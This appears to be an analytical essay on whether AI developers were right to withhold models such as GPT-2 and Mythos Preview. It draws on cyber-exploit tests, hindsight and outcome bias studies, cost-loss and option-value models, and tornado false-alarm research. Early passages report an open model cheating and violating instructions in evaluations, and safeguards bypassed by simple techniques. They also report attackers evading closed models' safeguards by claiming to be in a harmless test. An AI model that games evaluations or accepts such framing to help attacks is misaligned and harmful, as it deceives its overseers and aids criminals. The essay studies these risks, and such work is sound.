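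GLM-5.3, released in August, came much closer. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), said that models with such abilities "have now arrived". In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making an open competitor look dangerous, but the US government's testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

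Other tests give reasons to doubt that GLM-5.3 is a full equal. The security company Irregular saw it succeed at some multistage attacks, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it violated instructions in separate evaluations. If a model cheats on tests, its scores may exaggerate its skill. For Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a researcher gave five models a working exploit for PHP, a programming language that most websites use, and asked them to adapt it to a specific remote server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours. GLM-5.3 got the exploit to work locally but had not broken into the server after more than 20 hours. However, this test had only one target, and Mythos 5.1 is newer than the model Anthropic withheld in April.

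Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had treated GLM-5.3 as a test of the April warning. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence of change. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, there would have been more security incidents but the world "would have been more or less fine". Like Quiggin, he looked for damage where people lacked the precaution.

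Within weeks, the evidence supported him less well. Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* describes what some experts have called "Black October". On 20 October, PHP's maintainers announced an emergency update for two serious flaws that researchers had learned to exploit with AI. Governments took some websites offline. The same month, Reuters reported that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft described automated attacks on hundreds of organisations. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) attributes an AI-assisted attack using the PHP flaws to a suspected China-linked group.

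Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his earlier view but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" described a period of expensive and difficult repairs, though he still distinguished such repairs from public infrastructure going down.

The October attacks mean that the autumn was not quiet, but many of them can't be blamed on open weights. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites a report that hackers used models from Anthropic, Moonshot of China and Elon Musk's AI company to automate much of their attack on 400 Latin American financial institutions. The hackers apparently got round some safeguards by telling the models that they were in a harmless test. If so, closed models with safeguards contributed to the harm too. The researcher who found the PHP flaws used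 an OpenAI model under a programme for vetted users, and Hacktron says open models have not yet produced comparable complete attacks.

Hacktron also found no convincing public evidence that attackers had exploited the PHP flaws on a large scale in the days after the announcement. It suggests that criminals held back because stolen data is hard to turn into money and they fear prison. It also suspects that the models criminals can use freely aren't yet good enough to adapt the exploit to each target. If so, the absence of mass attacks with GLM-5.3 is weak evidence of what criminals could have done with Mythos Preview.

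Even if a model released in August had been exactly as capable as Mythos Preview, it would not have shown what an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have done. By August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for four months, and Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Repairing a vulnerability protects the software's users against every attacker who might exploit it, including one with GLM-5.3. Italy may have benefited from American work on Y2K in the same way. Serious attacks with GLM-5.3 would therefore support Anthropic's warning more strongly than a lack of them would count against it.

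Investigators could estimate the effect of fixes by comparing computers that have a particular fix with computers that don't, during the same months. Suppose that attackers break into 2% of servers without the fix and 0.2% of servers with it, and that 900 servers in every 1,000 have it. Attackers would break into about four of the 1,000, compared with 20 if none had the fix, so the fix would have prevented about 16 break-ins. This would somewhat exaggerate the benefit, because owners who are slow to update probably neglect other defences too. Investigators would still have to work out how many fixes came sooner because Anthropic withheld the model.

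GPT-2 is a much stronger test than Mythos of whether precautions prevented misuse. OpenAI eventually published the same weights it had withheld, without safeguards, and others had already released a copy. After November 2019, the only protection left was what people had learned during the delay, which is unlikely to have held back propagandists and spammers for years. OpenAI's precautions therefore probably don't explain the lack of notable misuse. Mythos is a weaker test because Anthropic's safeguards are still in place, and GLM-5.3, the best available substitute for an unrestricted Mythos, had been public for only about two months when the PHP flaws were announced.

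## When is it fair to judge a warning by its outcome?

If OpenAI's precautions don't explain why GPT-2 did so little harm, the model was probably close to harmless. But that doesn't mean OpenAI should have known this in February 2019. People who know how something turned out find it hard to judge what anyone could have known beforehand, and psychologists have studied two errors they make.

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem to have been more predictable than it was. Someone who says that GPT-2 was obviously harmless all along may be showing this bias. Outcome bias lets the result sway people's judgment of a decision, even when they know exactly what odds the decision-maker faced. For example, a person shows outcome bias if they accept that there was a 5% risk of serious harm but call the delay foolish because no harm came.

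### How an ending changes the odds people remember

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave Israeli students passages of about 150 words on episodes they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence giving a different ending, which was a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Only one of these endings was true. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the facts in the passage. The other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, and Fischhoff used 80 to 100 students for each episode.

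The students who had read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21% among students who had read no ending and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind. In every one, the reported ending seemed more probable to those who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

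These results alone don't prove that the students made a mistake. An ending is information, and a student who learns that the Gurkhas won might sensibly conclude that such wars are harder for the British than the passage suggested. Fischhoff's next two experiments are harder to explain that way. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, and he asked most of another class of 94 to guess the answers of students who hadn't known it. Compared with the estimates of people who had read no ending, both groups still gave too much probability to the ending they had read, by 9.2 points when answering for themselves and 8.7 when guessing for others.

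Fischhoff describes another study in the same paper that is closer to the case of a quiet release, because it included events that did not happen. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Up to six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

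Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found hindsight bias, with an effect size of 0.60. (An effect size of 1 means that two groups' averages differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary.) But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect size of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The third study, by Pinto in 2024, also failed to replicate the effect. Its title is very similar to that of Seda and colleagues' paper, and it describes its main result in almost the same words, so the two may report the same data.

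Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings over the past fifty years, so the failure to find it in Brazil doesn't show that it is a myth. But the result does suggest that the size of the effect varies a lot, so nobody can correct for it by taking a fixed ten points off a critic's confidence.

### Rating the same decision after good and bad results

The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate the quality of the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The man recovered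 in one version of the case and died in another.

Across all the matched pairs of cases, the students rated the decision 0.70 points higher when it turned out well. They saw both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect look smaller. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but they had shown the bias too.

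In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart operation case with 692 people recruited online. They registered their plan in advance and showed each person only one version of the case.

| Study | Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988, 20 students | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
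| 1988, 20 students | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2023, 692 people | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| 2023, 692 people | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effect sizes in the 2023 replication were 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, which are large for psychology. However, most participants said that one should take the outcome into account. The 44 who said that one shouldn't still rated the decision higher after a success, with an effect size of 0.64, but this estimate is imprecise because the group was so small. For everyone else, some of the effect may come from a different idea of what a good decision is, rather than a failure to apply their own standard.

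Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, with 40 people, most closely resembles a developer's decision to withhold a model. A man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and he will find out what the gamble would have paid even if he turns it down. He takes the $200. People rated his choice lower if the gamble would have won, even though he had no way to foresee that. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave it 9.3, compared with 15.1 if the gamble would have lost.

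A developer that withholds a model also turns down a gamble, and an uneventful release later can make it seem that the gamble would have turned out well. The experiment suggests that people will then judge the decision too harshly. But the man in the experiment learned exactly what he had missed, while an uneventful release is only a rough guide to what would have happened with an earlier one, especially if the developer has added safeguards since.

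Outcomes also affect whom people trust with the next decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a partner choosing between two decks of cards, with $20 for each of them if the card was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In two versions of the story, the partner drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, but it is a mistake after a red card, because the unknown deck now looks better than before. Yet when the partner won, 13 students became more willing to let the partner decide again and 1 became less willing. When the partner lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. A developer may likewise lose trust when a calm year follows its warning, largely regardless of how well it weighed the evidence.

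### The same bias after a disaster

Defenders of caution can draw a good reply to critics of GPT-2's delay from these experiments, but they would have to give it up if a released model caused a disaster. Someone who had guessed at the danger without evidence would then look wise, and a developer that had tested the model carefully and found a small risk would look reckless.

Bernstein (2016) gives a real case of this kind in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*. In October 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before an earthquake that killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. Bernstein thinks the court probably overestimated what the group should have known, because it knew the earthquake had happened. Appeal judges later acquitted the scientists.

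The bias may be stronger after a disaster than after a quiet release. In Baron and Hershey's gambles, the outcome changed people's ratings by an average of 9.9 points when someone took the gamble and 5.0 when someone declined it. If that pattern holds for AI, people will be more unfair to a developer that takes a reasonable risk and is unlucky than to one that holds back a harmless model. A developer that cares about its reputation would then have a reason to be too cautious. But this is a guess based on gambles for small sums, and the developer also has a reason to release, since it loses sales while it waits.

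### When an outcome is good evidence about a decision

Baron and Hershey made outcomes irrelevant by telling people everything the decision-maker knew. They noted that people judging real decisions often lack some of that information, and can then learn something about it from the result. An investor who knows nothing about how a fund picks its shares can reasonably think less of the manager after ten bad years. Baron and Hershey thought outcomes were most useful when the decision-maker knows much more than the judge, and especially when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead.

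Hershey and Baron returned to the subject in *Judgment by outcomes: When is it justified?* (1992). In a reply also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) describes them as objecting that research had failed to show that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz thought their objection relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that if rain makes the street wet, and the street is wet, it must have rained.

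An outcome doesn't prove that a decision was good or bad, but it is evidence if it happens more often after one kind of decision than the other. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory's warning rests on careful tests. Visible harm follows the release in 30% of cases where the tests were careful and 5% where they weren't. A quiet release should then lower the outsider's estimate to 42%, and visible harm should raise it to 86%. If the outsider can read the tests and see that they were careful, neither result should change that judgement.

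Outsiders usually can't see all the evidence behind an AI laboratory's warning. Anthropic could not safely publish most of what Mythos Preview had found, and OpenAI said little about how its staff had assessed the risk when it announced GPT-2. Both companies also stood to gain attention from a warning. Outsiders would therefore be mistaken to ignore what happened afterwards, and Marcus can fairly count it as evidence.

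Some outcomes are much better evidence than others of what a laboratory knew. Whether criminals launch a wave of attacks depends on their skill, how quickly companies repair their software and what other models are available, but none of these affects whether Mythos Preview had found the flaws Anthropic described. Anthropic published hashes of some files in April. If those files contain working exploits for serious flaws, a calm summer gives little reason to doubt that the company had grounds for concern. Finding them empty would badly damage its case, even after a summer full of cyberattacks.

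Outcomes can also inform the next decision. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from an unknown deck, where each card drawn gives some information about the rest. This learning may come with hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people who learned some true values remembered their old estimates as more accurate than they had been, and also made better estimates for new objects. Seeing GPT-2 turn out harmless may therefore help someone judge the next text generator of its kind, while making them worse at judging what OpenAI could have known in 2019.

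Judging people by results can be practical even when they may have decided well. Baron and Hershey note that it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, so it can make sense to punish people more when the consequences are worse. A laboratory that loses credibility after each false alarm has a reason to check its evidence before warning again. But a laboratory that correctly warns of a 5% risk will see no harm 19 times out of 20. If it loses credibility each time no harm follows, it will learn to keep quiet about 5% risks.

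### Reconstructing what people knew

Deciding to ignore the outcome is not enough, since Fischhoff's students tried to and mostly failed. Seeing how someone reached a decision seems to help more. In an experiment on predicting bankruptcies, Fisher and colleagues found that outcomes affected performance ratings less when evaluators could observe the decision process. Before considering the result, people judging an AI warning can similarly reconstruct the evidence and the range of expert opinion at the time of the warning.

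Anyone judging a warning should start with documents written before the outcome was known. Later histories are less reliable, and Meuer (2022) cites research that found hindsight bias even in Wikipedia articles. Hindsight bias affects memories too. Shevlane's interviews with OpenAI staff continued into 2021, well after the full release of GPT-2. If those staff were like the people in the Nixon study, some will have remembered being less worried than they were. Brundage's defence of the decision as right given what was known at the time came later still, so the documents from 2019 should carry more weight than his recollection.

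A reconstruction of what experts believed at the time must include those who turned out to be wrong. In 2019 Howard and Zelikman both expected people to misuse GPT-2, while other researchers treated the fuss as a joke. OpenAI said it was unsure, which was well within this range of opinion. The disagreement makes it hard to argue that every competent person could see the model was harmless, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was right to withhold it.

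It is harder to judge which evidence mattered, because knowing the outcome affects that judgment too. Fischhoff's students also rated the importance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Students who had read that the British won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.1. In 2019, a reader could just as well have treated GPT-2's huge improvement at following long passages as the decisive fact as OpenAI's admission that the model often wrote nonsense. Knowing the outcome can make the admission seem like the fact that should have settled the question.

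Anyone judging the decision should write down their verdict before considering what happened next. If the outcome then changes their verdict, they should be able to name what it revealed about the developer's knowledge or skill. For GPT-2, that might be an internal test from January 2019 in which would-be spammers found the model useless, but no such test has come to light. Without such a discovery, they can still lower their estimate of how dangerous similar models are because the release was uneventful, but they have no reason to think worse of the decision.

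## When is withholding a sound decision under uncertainty?

Judging a decision by what people knew at the time requires some idea of what a good decision would have been. Weather forecasters have a simple standard, the cost-loss model, for deciding when a warning is worth the trouble it causes.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) explains the model with Aesop's fable. A shepherd boy thinks there may be a wolf and must decide whether to call the villagers. If six of them come, each loses an hour's work worth $10, so the cost, C, is $60 whether or not there is a wolf. If they stay away and a wolf comes, it kills three sheep worth $200 each, so the loss, L, is $600. If the probability of a wolf is p, the expected loss from staying silent is p × L. The boy should call whenever this is greater than C, which means whenever p is greater than C/L, or 10%.

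If the boy follows this rule, as many as nine in ten of his alarms may be false even if he has made no mistake. The villagers in the fable lost patience after two or three. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's real error may have been overestimating how rational the villagers were.

### The rule for withholding a model

Villagers who come running save all the sheep, but a developer that withholds a model may prevent only part of the harm, because other people can build something similar. Let r be the share of the harm that withholding averts. Releasing the model leads to an expected harm of p × L. Withholding it costs C and still leaves an expected harm of (1 − r) × p × L. Withholding is therefore better if

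p × L × r > C

or, equivalently, if p is greater than C / (L × r).

Suppose that a delay loses 1 unit of benefit, that the harm would be 100 units, and that withholding would avert half of it. The threshold probability of harm is then 1 / (100 × 0.5), or 2%. Across 100 decisions to withhold, each taken exactly at this threshold, the delays lose 100 units in total. Release would have caused harm in 2 of the 100 cases, and withholding averts 50 units in each, so it also saves 100 units and the developers break even. In the other 98 cases, release would have caused no harm, and the delay will turn out to have been unnecessary.

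Someone with outcome bias would call those 98 decisions foolish, although they were as well judged as the other 2. But the 98% applies only to decisions at the threshold. Roulston and Smith point out that the share of false alarms also depends on how often the forecaster is nearly certain. If every probability from 0 to 100% were equally common and a developer withheld at anything above 2%, only 49% of its decisions to withhold would be unnecessary.

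People who disagree about p, like the laboratory and the outsider in the made-up case at the start, need to settle their disagreement only if the threshold lies between their estimates.

C and L should include everyone's losses. A company that counts only its own will release too readily, because it loses sales by waiting but won't pay for most of the damage that spammers or hackers do with its model. Publicity can instead encourage a company to withhold. Marcus's charge against Anthropic implies that the company gained by withholding Mythos Preview, because the attention raised its valuation. Such a company would gain by withholding even a harmless model, though its decision to withhold could still be right for everyone else.

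### When others can copy the model

The threshold rises quickly as r falls. The table shows how high p must be to justify a delay that costs 1 unit.

| Share of harm averted (r) | Threshold if the harm is 100 units | Threshold if the harm is 10,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.001 | Never justified | 10% |
| 0 | Never justified | Never justified |

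A larger harm can make up for a small r, but if r is zero, withholding averts nothing, however great the harm. People who argue that a model is extremely dangerous and that anyone can copy it therefore weaken their own case for withholding it, though they may still have a good case for warning people or building defences.

The value of r also depends on who would do the harm. Howard thought that a foreign government was the most likely serious abuser of GPT-2 and could easily afford to build its own model. Suppose that 80% of the expected harm comes from governments, which withholding doesn't affect, and 20% from amateurs, whom it stops nine times out of ten. Then r is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, even though withholding works well against most of the people who might want the model.

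Since r usually falls with time, a developer should ask whether the next month of delay is worth its cost. Suppose that p is 5%, L is 100 and each month of delay costs 0.2 units. The first month averts 10% of the harm, and each later month averts half as much as the one before. Delay therefore reduces the expected harm by 0.5 units in the first month, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third. The developer should withhold the model for two months and then release it, even if it is just as dangerous as before. Releasing it then would not mean that the delay was a mistake.

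From August 2019, when anyone could get a replica of GPT-2, r was close to zero for ordinary misuse. OpenAI could justify the remaining delay of more than two months only by what it hoped to learn or the precedent it hoped to set. By contrast, no open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview until August, so withholding it could still avert a good deal of harm during Anthropic's nine-week delay.

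### What the delay costs

Withholding a model deprives the public of its benefits, which critics often say supporters of withholding forget. The loss is the difference in usefulness between the withheld model and the best one people can already use, just as marginal risk is the difference in harm. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, most customers could still use its Opus models, which were nearly as good for many purposes. In 2019 the public had smaller versions of GPT-2, and few people urgently needed the full one. Neither delay seems to have harmed ordinary users much, though a long delay of a model that could help find new medicines might.

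A more serious drawback is slower work on defences. Zellers and Cohen both argued that researchers needed models like GPT-2 to learn to detect machine-written text. If withholding a model slows defenders more than attackers, it adds to the harm it was supposed to reduce, so r is negative. Withholding the model from everyone would then be unjustified, however likely the danger.

Giving the model to defenders first can avoid much of this loss. Suppose half of the 1 unit lost to delay comes from slower defensive work. If selected defenders get access, C falls to 0.5. If their repairs also raise r from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold drops from 2% to 0.5 / (100 × 0.8), or about 0.6%. This was the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, and it makes a stronger case for withholding than OpenAI had with GPT-2, which went to a few research partners rather than to the websites that would have had to filter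 its output. But the benefit depends on choosing the right defenders, and small software projects outside the programme did not get early access.

### The precautionary principle

Some people defend withholding with the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle forbids an action that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions also carry risks, so the principle, applied consistently, would forbid them too. Releasing Mythos Preview might have helped criminals attack hospitals, but withholding it might have left some hospitals with flaws that their staff could have found with its help. Nobody could have shown in April 2026 that either course was safe, so the strong principle rules out both.

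Sunstein's objection doesn't work against weaker versions of the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This principle is compatible with the cost-loss rule, which counts the risks of both acting and not acting. But applying it still requires a difficult estimate of whether withholding a particular model is cost-effective.

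Another way to be cautious is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which decision theorists call the maximin rule. This rule can favour releasing a dangerous model. If someone else might release an equivalent model the next day, withholding could fail completely. Its worst outcome is then the full harm plus the losses from the delay, whereas the worst outcome of releasing is the full harm alone. A developer following the rule should therefore release its model, but the possibility of an equivalent release seems a poor reason to do so if it is very unlikely.

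### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

One weakness of the cost-loss rule is that it can justify withholding a model over an extremely unlikely harm if the claimed harm is large enough. Suppose someone claims that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing 10 trillion units of harm, and that withholding it would avert half of that harm. The expected reduction in harm is 5,000 units, which far outweighs a delay that does 1 unit of harm. If a critic replies that the probability is much lower, the person can name a larger harm. Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging, after a story about an unarmed mugger who persuades his victim to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

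One answer is that withholding a model may risk equally vast harms. The model might have found a flaw that someone could otherwise use to start a war. If the chance of that is also about one in a billion, the decision depends on which of two tiny probabilities is slightly larger. Nobody can estimate that difference, so such claims should have little influence on the decision.

Developers should not ignore every small probability. Engineers spend money to prevent accidents they expect less than once in a million years of operation, and they are right to if they calculated that figure from tests of the parts. Those tests could have produced an estimate a thousand times lower, and the engineers would then have spent less. A developer should likewise be able to name the evidence behind its p and the result that would have lowered it. People who agree on the cost-loss rule can still disagree about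 the harder cases in between, such as a 0.1% chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, where the evidence is mostly expert opinion.

The objection has little force against the warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI named spam, fake news and impersonation, which are familiar harms of limited size. Anthropic had measured the ability it was worried about. For withholding to be sound in either case, the probability of harm, p, perhaps had to be at least a few per cent, but the loss, L, did not have to be astronomical.

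### The value of being able to change one's mind

A developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back published weights. It may therefore do better to wait even when release has a positive expected value.

In 1974, the economists Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, showed that an irreversible decision under uncertainty calls for more than a comparison of average costs and benefits. People who keep a valley wild can still build on it later, but if they build on it and then wish they had kept it wild, they can't restore it. The OECD calls this advantage of waiting quasi-option value and describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and people can learn more before taking it.

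Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the model in two periods. In a version for open weights, let b be the net benefit in the second period of having the model public, which is negative if the model is dangerous. Not having it public is worth zero. A developer that waits and learns nothing will release in the second period only if the average of b is positive, which gives it max(E[b], 0), where E means the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. A developer that learns the true value of b first will release only if b itself is positive, which gives it E[max(b, 0)] on average. The option value is the difference:

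E[max(b, 0)] − max(E[b], 0)

This can't be negative, because a developer that has learned the truth can always do what it would have done without knowing it. The result holds even for a developer that doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being dangerous. In each period that it is public, a harmless model produces a benefit of 10 units and a dangerous one produces a net loss of 70. The expected benefit of having the model public is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 70, or 2 units per period.

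| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the weights now | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, and learn whether the model is dangerous | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Offer hosted access now, and withdraw it if the model proves dangerous | 2 | 9 | 11 |

If the developer ignores what it might learn, publishing now appears to be worth 4 units and waiting only 2. If it expects to learn the truth, waiting is worth 9, because it will release the model in the 90% of cases where the model is harmless and withhold it otherwise. The option value is 9 − 2 = 7 units, which makes waiting the better choice. Yet in that 90% of cases, people will be able to complain that the developer wasted time in which everyone could have been using the model.

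Waiting can be worthwhile even if the developer's tests are imperfect. If they detect a dangerous model half the time and never raise a false alarm, there is still a 5% chance that the developer will release a dangerous model by mistake. Waiting is then worth 9 − 0.05 × 70, or 5.5 units, which is better than 4. Waiting stops being worthwhile only if the tests would detect fewer than about 29% of dangerous models.

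The last row of the table puts numbers on Mowshowitz's argument for staged release, which is that the developer can check whether its fear is justified while it can still switch the model off. With hosted access, the developer gains the expected benefit of the first period and can still stop in the second, as Anthropic did when it cut off every user of Fable 5.

However, the argument depends on how much damage the model can do before anyone switches it off. If a dangerous model did 200 units of net damage in its first period instead of 70, hosted access would be worth −11 (9 − 20) in that period and 9 in the next, a total of −2. Keeping the model in-house for tests would still be worth 9. Hosted release is a good way to learn about harms that build up slowly, such as spam, but not about a single disastrous attack. Switching off a model also doesn't erase a competing model that someone has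 already trained on its answers.

A developer must also be willing to stop a release. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. A company that would release the next version whatever happened gains only a delay from keeping the option to stop. OpenAI never said which findings would have stopped the full release of GPT-2, so it is hard to tell how much that option was worth.

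### What if a developer can learn only by releasing?

The case for waiting assumes that information arrives while the developer waits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed this too. He called it independent learning, meaning that people find out about the consequences of development whether or not they develop. The assumption is reasonable for a valley if scientists can study similar valleys elsewhere. It is much less reasonable for AI, because developers discover many kinds of misuse only when large numbers of people use a model. This is OpenAI's main argument for iterative deployment. In the example, a developer that can learn nothing without releasing would get 2 units by waiting and 4 by publishing at once.

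Staged release is partly a response to this uncertainty, but the early users may not resemble the people who would misuse the model. Software companies looking for flaws in their own products can reveal how capable a model is, but they reveal much less about what criminals will do with it. If nobody misuses a small version of GPT-2, that is weak evidence that nobody would misuse a larger version that writes better.

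Waiting can help even if the developer learns nothing, as long as it uses the time to make the model safer. If new safeguards cut the probability of danger from 10% to 1%, release in the second period is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 70, or 9.2 units. That is slightly more than the 9 units from learning whether the unprotected model is dangerous. Anthropic's delay was valuable mainly because it allowed time for safeguards, since the product it sold in June had classifiers designed for the danger it had described in April.

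Even if there is always more to learn, option value doesn't justify waiting forever. The value of waiting falls as less remains to be learned, while the public goes without the model's benefits for as long as the developer waits. Waiting can also close off options. If a rival releases a similar model without safeguards, the developer loses the chance to introduce the capability carefully and can't regain it by releasing its own model later.

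### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

A sound policy of withholding will produce many false alarms, which may lead people to ignore a later correct warning. Roulston and Smith added this effect to the cost-loss model by assuming that people comply with fewer warnings as forecasters lower the probability at which they warn.

In the simplest case, all forecast probabilities are equally common, protecting oneself costs almost nothing, and the share of people who heed warnings equals the probability at which forecasters start issuing them. Forecasters who warn at 10% would warn of nearly all disasters, but only 10% of people would listen, averting about 10% of the harm. If forecasters waited until they were 90% sure, most people would listen, but many disasters would come without a warning, and only about 17% of the harm would be averted. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%,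 which averts 38%. Britain's weather service was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which would look far too high if everyone always complied.

These results depend on how much trust people lose after false alarms. In another of Roulston and Smith's cases, where users were only slightly intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cut the expected cost by more than half. When high probabilities were rare and users were very intolerant, it cut the cost by less than 5%, because people ignored nearly all warnings anyway.

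#### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, they expected 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, with other conditions the same. They inferred that people had stopped responding to warnings, but did not observe what people did when they heard them.

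For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. They estimated that a false-alarm rate 10 percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

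But most people hadn't noticed the false alarms. More than half the warnings in most areas were false, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. The rates people perceived also didn't predict what they did. It is hard to see how people could lose trust because of false alarms they didn't notice, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues urged caution too. The response rate was only 11%, and the 804 respondents lived in just 17 places, each with its own storm, so the sample provides less evidence than its size suggests.

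*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual rate of false alarms in a county, which averaged almost 90%, did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to have taken action. Perhaps people there were so used to false alarms that a few more made no difference, but the surveys can't establish that.

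#### Salting the roads

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls the false alarms. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students manage a road-maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the probability of freezing was at least 20%. Some students received computer-generated advice to salt at 20%, and others at 10%, 30% or 40%. LeClerc analysed the results of 354 students.

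| Probability at which the computer advised salting | False alarms | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

(A compliance score of 1 means that students followed the advice no more often than they would have by chance agreement, judging from students who received no advice.)

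Students trusted the advice more as false alarms fell, but they followed it most at the middle thresholds. Those who received the most cautious advice complied less than those advised at a 20% threshold, which supports the story of the boy who cried wolf. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made almost no difference, and at 40% students followed the advice less, even though they trusted it slightly more.

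This may explain why researchers describe the work differently. Lim and colleagues cite the published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), as evidence against a false-alarm effect, because lowering the false-alarm rate did not significantly increase compliance. But LeClerc reported in his dissertation that the false-alarm level significantly affected both trust and compliance. Each description fits part of the table. The false-alarm rates differed by only 15 percentage points, so the experiment can't show what would happen if nearly every warning were false.

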